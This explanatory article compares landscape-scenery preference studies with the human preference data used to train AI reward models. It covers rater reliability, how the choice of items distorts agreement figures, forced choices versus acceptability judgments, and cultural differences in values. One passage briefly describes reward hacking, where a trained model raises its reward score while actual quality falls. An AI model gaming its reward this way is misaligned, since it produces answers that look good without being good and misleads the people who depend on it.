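# How stable are averaged human preference ratings across raters, experts and cultures?

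## Scenery ratings, reward models and four kinds of stability

A pooled preference rating averages many people's scores or choices about one thing into a single number, which researchers treat as the group's view. Since the 1970s, landscape researchers have pooled ratings of scenery so that planners can weigh a forest's appearance against its timber and water. Developers of AI systems now pool people's choices between AI-written answers and train their systems to produce answers that score well. In both fields, a rater is a person who judges, an item is the thing judged (a photograph or an AI response), and an item's pooled average is its mean rating over all raters. A pooled average is trustworthy only to the extent that it would come out the same again, and there are several ways it can fail to.

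### Why agencies began to measure scenery

In the United States, the work grew out of a dispute over logging. Demand for timber from the national forests rose after the Second World War, and by 1965 managers in the U.S. Forest Service expected to meet it by clearcutting, which means felling every tree in a stand at once. The agency's *Background and History of Scenery Management* describes clearcutting as the most economically efficient method and the most disruptive to scenery. People who objected to such projects had little evidence comparable to the engineers' figures. USGS's *Landscape esthetics* (1969) noted that the testimony for dams, highways and power plants differed greatly in volume and kind from the testimony against them.

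Congress then made appearance a legal concern in *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), which committed the federal government to "aesthetically and culturally pleasing surroundings" for all Americans. The act also required agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" due weight alongside economic and technical considerations.

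The U.S. Forest Service first relied on trained staff to judge scenery. Its *National Forest Landscape Management, Volume 2* (1974) set out a system in which specialists, rather than ordinary viewers, sort land into "distinctive", "common" and "minimal" classes, mainly by the variety of its landforms, rock, water and vegetation. Researchers doubted that the public saw land this way. Kaplan (1985), in *The analysis of perception via preference*, cites a study of rivers and marshes in Utah in which litter made scenes more varied but no better liked. Expert assessment and ratings by panels of viewers have competed ever since. According to Daniel (2001), in *Whither scenic beauty?*, experts came to dominate management practice, while viewer panels came to dominate research.

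### How a panel rates a landscape

The best-known panel method is Scenic Beauty Estimation, which the psychologist Terry Daniel and the economist Ron Boster developed in the pine forests of Arizona. In the procedure described in *Measuring Landscape Esthetics* (Daniel and Boster, 1976), a photographer walks through an area along random compass bearings, stops after a fixed number of paces, and takes a picture at eye level in a random direction. The randomness prevents the photographer from favoring good views. The researchers then draw 15 to 25 slides per area, shuffle the slides from all the areas together, and show each for five to eight seconds. Raters score each slide with a whole number from 0 (very low scenic quality) to 9 (very high). Daniel and Boster found that 20 to 30 raters were enough for a fairly uniform population. About 100 slides was close to the limit for all but the most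 motivated raters.

The simplest summary is the mean rating of each scene, and many researchers use only that. Kaplan has people rate some 24 to 60 photographs on a five-point scale and averages the ratings for each photograph. Daniel and Boster distrusted raw means because people use rating scales differently. In their invented example, one observer rates four landscapes 3, 1, 8 and 5, and another rates them 5, 3, 10 and 7. The second observer's ratings are all exactly two points higher, so the two may well see the same beauty but apply different standards.

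Their estimate removes such differences. For each observer, they calculate the share of an area's slides rated at or above each point on the scale, convert those shares to positions on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and average the positions. They then subtract the observer's average for a chosen base area, multiply by 100, and average over observers. The base area therefore always scores 0. Across the groups Daniel and Boster later tested, a heavily thinned area with rows of logging debris averaged −37, and an open, grassy, intensively managed one averaged 13.

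Other researchers asked for choices instead of scores. *Visual Experiences of Sightseers*, by Wellman, Buhyoff and colleagues, describes an experiment with ten slides of beetle-damaged forest along the Blue Ridge Parkway, a scenic road in the eastern United States. People saw the slides in every possible pair and ticked the view they preferred. The team converted these choices to scores using a law that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an item varies a little around a typical value from one look to the next. If two scenes have nearly the same typical value, the impressions overlap and the choices split almost evenly. A more lopsided split means the typical values are further apart, so the proportions of choices give the distances between scenes on a scale.

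The drawback of paired choices is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten scenes to 4,950 for a hundred. Wellman and colleagues found that viewers tired after about a dozen slides. They also compared paired choices with Scenic Beauty Estimation on a shared set of slides, found the two scales about equally good, and switched to ratings.

Daniel and Boster were already planning to predict scores without a panel. They measured features such as downed wood and tree density in 90 slides and looked for equations linking these features to the panel's scores. With a good equation, a manager could estimate how much the public would like a logging plan without showing anyone a slide, except for occasional updates as tastes changed. The idea has since been used on a larger scale. IES's *The challenges of natural beauty measurement* mentions a 2017 Warwick Business School study with ratings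 of more than 200,000 images of Great Britain. The press reported that the study had trained a computer to recognize beautiful places.

### How a reward model is made

A reward model predicts people's preferences among AI responses, much as Daniel and Boster's equations were meant to predict their ratings of forest scenery. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to the pooled choices. The reward model is usually also a language model, with a small added part that outputs one number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In the last stage, the developers train the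 original model to write responses that earn high scores, after subtracting a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its earlier behavior.

The fitting step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a close relative of Thurstone's law. (Landscape researchers have used it as well, in an experiment that compared seven populations.) It gives the chance that a rater picks item a over item b:

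P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two items. If they are 3 and 2, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and 1/1.368 is about 0.73, so a should win about 73% of the time. Scores of 13 and 12 would give the same answer, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

Developers fit the formula by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters chose a, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. For landscapes, a researcher can keep a table with one score per scene. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated, so it learns to compute a score from the text. How accurate those scores are outside the rated examples is a separate question.

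This calculation does not record why the raters split. Seventy-three people who firmly prefer a and 27 who firmly prefer b give the same result as 100 people who all waver and pick a 73% of the time. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the usual setup, which assumes that every response has one fixed reward and that choices reveal it imperfectly. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula and the same pooled choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", and the score depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and what they assumed when fitting. If developers sample pairs evenly, for instance, the score ranks items as a Borda count would, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

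An error in the pooled score also does more harm in AI training than in forestry. A forest manager would use predicted beauty to compare a few plans, whereas an AI developer trains a system to raise the score, which can produce responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Raheja and Pochhi describe the typical pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the quality it was supposed to track peaks and then falls.

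### Where the comparison with scenery stops

Judging a scene beautiful differs from judging an answer true, harmless or fair. Philosophers have long argued over whether beauty lies in the object or in the observer. *Landschap Philia* (2025), a review of why people enjoy landscapes, quotes David Hume's view that the beauty of things "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them". Daniel and Boster took a middle position and inferred scenic beauty from a person's judgment in response to a landscape. On either view, the raters' responses are the main evidence. If nearly everyone on a well-chosen panel finds a lake beautiful, a researcher has no separate measurement of beauty that could prove them wrong.

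A factual answer can be right or wrong regardless of how people rate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a thousand raters make the same mistake, their average will be very stable. When a panel rates harm, the people who would suffer it may not be among the raters. A fairness judgment can depend on what one person is owed, and that person is owed no less because the other 99 raters are satisfied.

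So the landscape studies test the method of averaging ratings. They can show how many raters a steady average needs, or when an average hides a divided public, but they don't measure whether people agree on values. Two countries that rank mountain views alike may still disagree sharply about how a chatbot should discuss religion. Even for scenery, Daniel and Boster warned that a single average of public opinion might be a poor guide to policy, because a decision about land can matter a lot to one part of society and hardly at all to the rest.

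### Four questions about stability

An average rating is stable in one sense, called reliability, if other raters from the same population would produce the same average. Daniel and Boster tested this in eight experiments with new groups of college students and, in most cases, new slides of the same forest areas. Within each year's photographs, the results hardly changed from group to group. But all the raters were students, so adding more of them would only have made the estimate of the students' average more precise.

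Test-retest reliability is the degree to which the same raters give the same ratings again. Daniel and Boster thought it too weak a check on their method because it uses the same sample of people and the same sample of slides. But it does show how consistent each rater is, which a group average conceals. An average over many raters can stay stable while each of them changes their mind from week to week. A rater with very unusual tastes can also be perfectly consistent.

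The result may also depend on the items and the wording. When Daniel and Boster replaced their autumn 1971 slides with slides from the drier summer of 1972, the order of the areas stayed the same, but all the ratings fell and the gaps between them narrowed. Wording can have a larger effect. People tend to agree that "small clearings" make a forest more beautiful, and Daniel and Boster expected that calling them "small clearcut patches" could reverse the answer.

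Finally, ratings might differ between populations. Daniel and Boster showed slides of six areas to 26 groups of 7 to 114 people, including foresters, environmentalists, cattle growers and members of a Catholic parish. Most groups liked the grassy, managed area best and the thinned one with the debris least. But the cattle growers and other ranching groups rated the thinned area about as scenic as the base area, perhaps because they saw good grazing in open ground. The groups were not representative samples, so the results may not hold for ranchers or environmentalists in general.

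### Agreement between averages and between individuals

Comparisons of populations usually report a correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they show no such pattern, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Its meaning depends on what the lists contain. In the invented example below, two panels of two people rate the same five scenes from 0 to 9.

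| Scene | Ann | Ben | Mean, panel 1 | Cara | Dev | Mean, panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Meadow | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Pine wood | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Village | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Quarry | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The two columns of means correlate at 0.90, but individual raters agree much less. Ann's ratings correlate 0.16 with Cara's and 0.61 with Dev's, while Ben's correlate 0.53 with Cara's and −0.06 with Dev's. These four correlations average 0.31, although they come from the same twenty ratings as the means. The means agree so well because Ann's low rating of the meadow offsets Ben's high one, and the same happens for most of the other scenes. The example is designed so that these differences cancel. In a real panel they cancel only in part, and more fully as the panel grows.

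Neither kind of correlation depends on how high the ratings are overall. If Cara and Dev had each rated every scene two points lower, all the figures above would be the same. Similarly, among Daniel and Boster's groups, the landscape architects gave lower ratings overall than any other group but ranked the areas in much the same order as the foresters did.

A high correlation between averages is useful to a planner who must choose one view for thousands of visitors, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a particular visitor will like. Both panels' means put the lake above the meadow, yet Ben and Cara, half of the raters, prefer the meadow.

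## Choosing the items and the question

How closely two groups' averages agree depends on the scenes as well as on the people. Suppose two groups rate five scenes from 1 to 5, with these mean ratings:

| Scene | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel pit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Orchard | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Hayfield | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Birch wood | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Mountain lake | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The two columns correlate at about 0.97 across all the scenes, but at −1 across the middle three. Group A likes the birch wood best of those three and the orchard least, while group B ranks the three in the reverse order.

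This follows from how a correlation is calculated. One takes each scene's distance from the group's overall mean (3.22 for both groups), multiplies the two groups' distances together, adds up the products, and divides the sum by a measure of the total spread. The gravel pit contributes 2.96 to the sum and the lake 3.17. The orchard and the birch wood contribute about −0.04 each, so the disagreement over them barely lowers the correlation. If both groups gave the gravel pit 2.8 and the lake 3.6, the correlation would fall to 0.60, even though their disagreement about the orchard and the birch wood would be unchanged.

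These figures are all correct. A planner can rely on either group's ratings when deciding whether to screen off the gravel pit, but not when routing a trail through the orchard or the birch wood. Yang and Kaplan raise a similar worry about comparisons between cultures. Earlier researchers had mostly used natural scenes, such as forests and coasts, and had found strong correlations, but people can see the landscape in really different ways even when their ratings correlate strongly.

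A low correlation on a narrow set of scenes is weak evidence that two groups disagree. When the scenes' mean ratings differ by only 0.2 points, a slightly different sample of raters might reverse their order, so even two halves of the same group could appear to disagree.

### Easy comparisons in AI data

Comparisons of AI answers have the same problem when one answer is plainly bad. If a user asks about income tax and one answer is a recipe, nearly every rater will pick the other. Suppose two raters agree on 60% of close pairs and on every pair with a plainly bad answer. A dataset split evenly between the two kinds would show 80% agreement, and a reader might conclude that people largely want the same thing.

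*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with working AI systems. Five experts ranked the systems' research reports on computer-science questions, with two experts judging each comparison. The experts agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems and 73.1% of the time when comparing the best with the worst. The effect was larger for an automatic judge, an AI model that scored the same reports. Its agreement with the experts rose from 43.4% on the first comparison to 83.7% on the second, so a developer could nearly double such a judge's apparent accuracy by choosing which systems to compare.

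*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) shows a similar pattern for individual written responses, which panels of eight to ten people had scored. When two responses' panel scores were within 3 points of each other, a single rater picked the same response as the panel 49% of the time, which is about chance. When the scores were at least 23 points apart, the figure was 78%.

AI judges' scores also correlate less with human ratings on disputed responses. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's ratings fell from 0.43 over all responses to 0.28 over the most disputed ones. Part of that fall may be a range effect. A response can have a very high or very low mean rating only if its raters agree, so the means of disputed responses tend to bunch in the middle of the scale.

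Developers have a reason to keep easy pairs, since a reward model has to learn that relevant answers are better than irrelevant ones. But they should report agreement on close pairs separately. A capable system mostly has to choose between two decent answers, and the overall agreement rate is a poor guide to how well raters agree on those choices.

### Photographs and the places they show

Landscape researchers usually show photographs because taking raters to each site is slow and expensive. The ratings therefore describe the photograph, and photographs of the same place can differ.

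*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Landscape* (2020) compares ratings made on site and in virtual reality for 11 viewpoints in two Japanese cities, including a lakeside, a station square, a shrine and a mountain. Sixteen landscape-architecture students rated the views on site, and 21 others watched panoramic videos of them in a headset. The average beauty scores across all the views did not differ significantly, and the same three natural views scored highest in both conditions. But the station square, the shrine and the view from the mountain scored significantly higher on site. Students on site also rated the landscapes as more "unspoiled" (3.7 against 3.1 on a six-point scale) and less "homogeneous".

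The researchers concluded that virtual reality can substitute for a visit. That is reasonable for comparing views as different as a mountain and a shopping street, but the evidence for finer judgments is weak. With groups this small, a test will usually miss a moderate difference, so the groups may still differ on the eight views that showed no significant difference. The visitors also saw the views in a fixed order, while the headset group saw them in random order.

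Even the clouds in a photograph can affect how people rate a landscape. For *Assessing landscape aesthetic values*, Tasser, Lavdas and Schirpke took 29 photographs of the Alps on sunny days and edited the clouds out of a copy of each. They asked 124 people, most of them under 25, to rate all 58 pictures from 1 to 10 in random order. Ratings of the two versions differed significantly in 14 of the 29 pairs, where chance alone would produce one or two. Removing the clouds tended to lower the rating when the sky filled about a third of the picture and held only small clouds, and to raise it when a narrow strip of sky was heavily clouded.

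The team also fitted an equation that accounts for 95% of the variation in these effects, but it uses 19 measurements to explain 29 pairs and would probably be less accurate on new photographs. Some of the edited skies looked unnatural, which may have lowered their ratings. Still, the basic result is a problem for anyone comparing places from photographs. Tasser and colleagues cite other work in which people preferred landscapes at sunrise or sunset to the same landscapes under a plain blue sky, and liked them less in a thunderstorm. A planner who photographs one valley at noon and another at sunset is partly comparing the light. Most researchers avoid this by photographing only on sunny days, which makes the pictures comparable but leaves out how the place looks for much of the year.

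Raters' knowledge of a place can also affect their ratings. *The Importance of Site Familiarity to Landscape Photographic Assessments* covers 28 black-and-white photographs of a peninsula in Michigan. Adding captions initially raised the beauty ratings. Visiting the area raised the ratings of some photographs but not others, so a researcher could not correct for the effect by adding a constant to every photograph's rating.

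### Beauty, liking and acceptability

Changing the question can change the answer even when the picture stays the same. The Michigan raters' beauty ratings correlated strongly with how likely they said they would be to visit each place, but that doesn't show that the exact question hardly matters.

*Is Scenic Beauty a Proxy for Acceptable Management?* (Ribe, 2002) gives a reason for caution. Ribe showed 1,035 members of local organizations slides of mountain forests in Oregon and Washington, from wilderness to fresh clearcuts. Some groups rated the scenic beauty of the slides, and others rated how acceptable the land management was. Ribe then sorted the raters by their views on protecting the northern spotted owl, whose habitat was central to a bitter dispute over logging. Of the raters, 357 favored timber production, 350 favored protection, and 328 were in between.

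All three groups found very beautiful scenes acceptable, and ratings of beauty and acceptability correlated. But people who favored production rated acceptability higher than beauty and accepted some scenes they found ugly, while people who favored protection rated acceptability lower than beauty. The middle group gave similar ratings for both. Pooling all three groups would partly cancel the opposite gaps and make beauty look like a better stand-in for acceptability than it was for most people in the sample.

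A general question also leaves raters to decide what it means. In *Why do preferences differ between scene types?*, Purcell (2001) had people rate outdoor scenes for preference, familiarity and how restorative they seemed, meaning how well they might help someone recover from mental fatigue. Purcell argued that people use this restorative quality when they rate preference. Asking where someone would like to live brings in other considerations, such as schools and rent, and translating the question may change its meaning again.

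AI raters face the same uncertainty when they choose the "better" answer. One may reward accuracy, another warmth, and another brevity. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall ranking with the same expert's scores for separate qualities and found that they weighted the qualities differently. One expert's choices followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Their disagreement over which report was better was partly a disagreement about what to look for. (People may also answer inconsistently when someone merely rewords a prompt, which is a different problem.)

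### Candidates that differ in values

Two equally good answers may be so similar that raters have nothing to disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, raters' choices between them won't show who would prefer a religious one, even if more raters are added.

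To find out how often this happens, the team ran a survey and a model test side by side. The survey firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel tips, jokes and personal advice, and each person saw 20 of them. For each prompt, people chose among four answers. One was the ordinary answer of Llama, Meta's AI model. The team selected the other three by hand from answers that Llama wrote on instruction. Two of these took opposite positions on some dimension of values, and the third was balanced.

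Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from a worldwide survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, participation). The team scored a choice 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. They gave the same prompts to 21 AI models and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. GPT-4o matched the team's hand labels 80–91% of the time.

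In every country, people's scores centered on the balanced position but varied widely around it. Countries differed little from one another on these everyday prompts. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The team took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The 41% figure compares average positions on two dimensions, so it doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy. Someone outside the range may still be happy with most answers. The spread among people is also partly noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions together, or about seven on each if the prompts divided evenly. If people picked one of the three hand-made answers at random each time, about a quarter of them would land at least 0.2 away from the middle after seven choices.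 The model scores vary less because they average over all the prompts. But this noise cannot explain why the models lean to one side, so the lean is the more secure finding.

The survey also doesn't measure how often ordinary AI answers divide people. The team chose hand-made answers that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible, so the answers were designed to divide people. The main analysis excludes every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer. The survey does establish that people will make different choices when the options differ in values.

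### Negatively correlated sampling

The usual way to get several candidate answers is to run a model several times independently, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every prompt, 15% would correspond to about a 4% chance on each run, because 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Increasing the randomness did not reliably increase the variety of values.

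In negatively correlated sampling, having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The team did this by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The earlier answers are in the model's context when it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

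Other researchers disagree about how alike AI answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* presents different models' answers to open-ended prompts as strikingly similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which will always be less alike than answers to the same prompt. They still found some similarity with a fairer baseline. They also found that prompting reliably increased the variety of answers, which fits Zhang and colleagues' result.

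Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn. They used prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favors one value, such as tradition. Training on choices among ordinary candidates, even ones from 21 different models, barely moved the model toward that value. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, the retrained versions beat the original about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows how much a model can learn from the candidates but doesn't measure what people want. The team tested only the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions and acknowledged that the method's benefit for other kinds of preference is less certain.

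They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three of the answers were negatively correlated and one was ordinary, and in later turns all four were negatively correlated. Raters were asked to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters split on a single prompt.

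The raters are not representative of their countries. The team hired them through a data-labeling company and required some English, and 69% of those in India were men. To compensate, the team identified a subset of 2,215 raters that roughly matches each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. Because the candidate answers are deliberately varied, raters may disagree more in this dataset than they would over a chatbot's everyday answers.

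### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice produces a winner even when the rater would have accepted several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be reasonable, depending on what the user means by Malaysia.

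The team generated prompts from topics on Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and collected three AI answers to each. Three people marked every answer to a prompt as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They could accept all three answers or none. The final data cover 20 participants, 107 prompts and 963 judgments. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each accepted by two or more raters, though not necessarily the same ones. A system that kept only the top answer would discard other answers that most raters accepted. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Malaysians judge answers from different but valid cultural, historical and regional viewpoints.

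The 79% figure cannot support that interpretation by itself. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 64.9%. Suppose that each of them had ignored the answers and tossed a weighted coin that came up "acceptable" 64.9% of the time. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer would be

3 × 0.649² − 2 × 0.649³ ≈ 0.717

The same formula then gives the chance that at least two of the three answers reach a majority:

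3 × 0.717² − 2 × 0.717³ ≈ 0.805

So the coins would produce several majority-accepted answers on about 80.5% of prompts, slightly more than the real raters did. They come close on other counts as well:

| Outcome | Observed | Expected from coins |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted answers | 85 of 107 | 86 |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers | 23 of 107 | 20 |
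| Times a rater accepted more than one answer to a prompt | 225 of 321 | 230 |
| Times a rater rejected all three answers | 6 of 321 | 14 |

The clearest difference is in the last row, perhaps because raters looked for at least one answer they could accept.

The raters may still have been careful, and culture may have played a part. Their written reasons sometimes mention local meanings. On a prompt about a village proverb, for example, they accepted both practical advice and an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation. But a high acceptance rate is enough to produce the 79%, whatever its cause. To test the cultural explanation, researchers would need many raters from each community to judge the same prompts, to see whether acceptance differs between communities. Here each prompt had three raters, assigned at random.

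The study gives better evidence that forced choices lose information. In 70% of cases, a rater accepted more than one answer, and a forced choice would have recorded only one of them. Chua and colleagues add that picking a winner for each prompt distorted the overall ranking. The answers labeled A won 57 prompts and those labeled B won 36, although raters accepted B more often (220 times against 212). On 44 prompts no single answer had the most acceptances, so an arbitrary rule picked the winner. The reversal may have occurred because that rule favored A.

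### Rating, choosing, tying or accepting

The designer of a preference study must decide what raters record about each item. Ratings show how good each item seems on its own, but they also reflect how people use the scale. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored texts from eight AI systems, and their mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Researchers can remove these differences in average, as Daniel and Boster did for scenery, but that would not have made the three raters agree, because their scores correlated at only about 0.17. The pooled averages seemed to separate the eight systems clearly, but the raters favored different systems, so the averages were not a good basis for predicting which one new raters would prefer.

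Forced choices avoid most problems of scale use. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares them with ratings for aesthetic judgments. When annotators rated single items, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Each annotator's ranking was closer to the group's when they chose between pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated single items (0.71 to 0.87). But a choice shows only which item the annotator prefers, so two excellent answers can produce the same 50–50 split as two terrible ones.

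Allowing ties lets people say that they see no difference, but they use the option unevenly. In the same comparison, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so on more than a quarter of pairs. The analyst's treatment of ties can then matter more than the raters' opinions. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, which gave 55.0% agreement. A more lenient count gave 82.9%. (They describe it as half credit, but half credit could have raised the figure to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave more.)

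A finer scale can record how strong a preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses five options, from "much better" for one answer through "about the same" to "much better" for the other. When ten people repeated their judgments three days later, they favored the same answer 68% of the time, and their "slightly better" choices were less consistent. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test less noisy, but it brings back the range problem because it removes the close calls.

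Asking whether each answer is acceptable keeps the information that a forced choice loses, but it has a scale problem of its own because some people are stricter than others. The Malaysian participants accepted between 1.33 and 2.69 answers per prompt on average. It also can't rank two answers that everyone accepts. If there is time, a designer could ask which answers are acceptable and then which of those the rater likes best. Together, the two questions would distinguish a 60–40 split among people who would be content with either answer from one in which each side rejects the other's choice.

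## How many raters and repeat ratings are needed

After choosing the items and the question, a researcher has to decide how many people to ask and whether to ask any of them twice. Asking more people makes the average more stable, and repeating the question shows whether each person's answers are consistent.

### Why an average can be steadier than its raters

Suppose that each rating of a scene is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to one rater on one occasion. The peculiar part includes personal taste as well as slips and whims. Let S be the variance of the shared part (how much it differs from scene to scene) and E the variance of the peculiar part. Two raters have only the shared part in common, so their ratings correlate at

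r = S / (S + E)

When k people average their ratings, the shared part stays the same. The peculiar parts partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to E/k. The averages of two separate panels of k people therefore correlate at S / (S + E/k). Rewriting this in terms of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

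R is the reliability of the average. If two raters typically correlate at 0.40, the formula gives:

| Raters in the panel | Calculation | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 / 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4 / 4.6 | 0.87 |
| 95 | 38 / 38.6 | 0.98 |

At this level of agreement, following Daniel and Boster's rule of 20 to 30 raters would give a reliability of 0.93 to 0.95, and tripling the panel would add very little.

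The formula assumes that the parts of the ratings peculiar to each rater are independent, so raters must not confer or be swayed in the same direction by anything else. It also assumes that their ratings vary by similar amounts and that any new raters come from the same population. The value of r applies only to the set of items it was measured on, because r falls when the scenes are nearly equal in beauty.

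### A reliable average and a typical person

Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, collected enough ratings to test the formula on real people. They recruited 757 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the beauty of photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes from 1 to 7. Each person rated one of four sets of 225 photographs (900 in total). Each photograph received between 104 and 368 ratings, about 190 on average.

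Brielmann and Pelli then split the raters at random into two halves 1,000 times and correlated the halves' average ratings each time. The mean correlation was 0.976. The formula predicts 0.98 for halves of 95 people, and the real figure is slightly lower partly because the smallest set had only 52 people in each half. The correlation between two individuals averaged just 0.40, so the high correlation between averages doesn't mean that Americans largely agree about beauty.

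Under the same model, the average predicts one new person's ratings with a correlation of √(r × R). With r at 0.40, this correlation rises from 0.52 for an average of three people to 0.59 for ten. Adding more raters cannot raise it above √0.40, or about 0.63, which is its value when the average is measured perfectly (R = 1).

Even a perfect average would account for only about 40% of the variation in a typical person's ratings, because the correlation between the two is 0.63 (0.63² = 0.40). Brielmann and Pelli's regression leads to nearly the same figure. Differences in how generously people rated overall explained 14% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the photographs' average ratings raised this to 49%. The averages therefore explained 35 of the remaining 86 percentage points, or 41%. They estimated that most of the rest was stable personal taste.

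Reports of agreement often give only the higher of these numbers. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticize this practice in research on first impressions, where most studies report Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates the reliability of the average rating, so it rises with the number of raters even when agreement between individuals stays the same. Thirty raters whose ratings correlate at an average of only 0.39 produce an alpha of 0.95. Kramer and colleagues recommend considering other measures, such as the average correlation between pairs of raters.

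Like any correlation, alpha is also unaffected by how high people rate overall. This is a problem when ratings are compared with a fixed threshold, such as 50 out of 100 for "harmful", because a panel that gives higher ratings may put items over the threshold that another panel would not. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe six versions of a related statistic and advise choosing among them based on the study's design and how the ratings will be used.

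### Reliability in landscape studies

Landscape researchers have been slow to report either kind of agreement. Palmer (2000), in *Reliability of Rating Visible Landscape Qualities*, argued that the reliability of individual ratings matters because every landscape assessment starts from individual judgments, even if someone later pools them. Palmer and Hoffman (2001), in *Rating reliability and representation validity in scenic landscape assessments*, found that relatively few studies reported reliability, and that those that did gave "reason for some concern". They also worried that landscape assessors could face challenges in court, because the U.S. Supreme Court had recently held that experts in every field must show that their testimony is reliable.

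*Analysis of Ratings* (Brown, Daniel and colleagues, 1990) describes RMRATE, a computer program for calculating reliability and examining how judges vary.

Feimer and Craik tested several ways of rating scenes typical of the land that the federal Bureau of Land Management administers, and found low reliability when only a few observers rated them. Reliability was also lower for scenes that showed the effects of development than for the same kinds of scenes before development. People rated features of the landscape more reliably than they rated how much a project had changed those features. Planners often want to know about these changes, but a panel large enough to rank undeveloped valleys may be too small to judge how a new mine would change one of them.

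Raters within one organization can agree closely because they share a bias, which only a comparison with outside raters can reveal. Palmer (2023), in *Three ways to assess reliability in professional visual impact assessment*, compared ratings across individuals, across repeat ratings by the same person, and across two firms. Reliability was generally good, though perhaps below the highest professional standard, and the comparison between firms showed possible signs of a slight bias toward clients.

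### Dennis, Massachusetts, after 10 and 20 years

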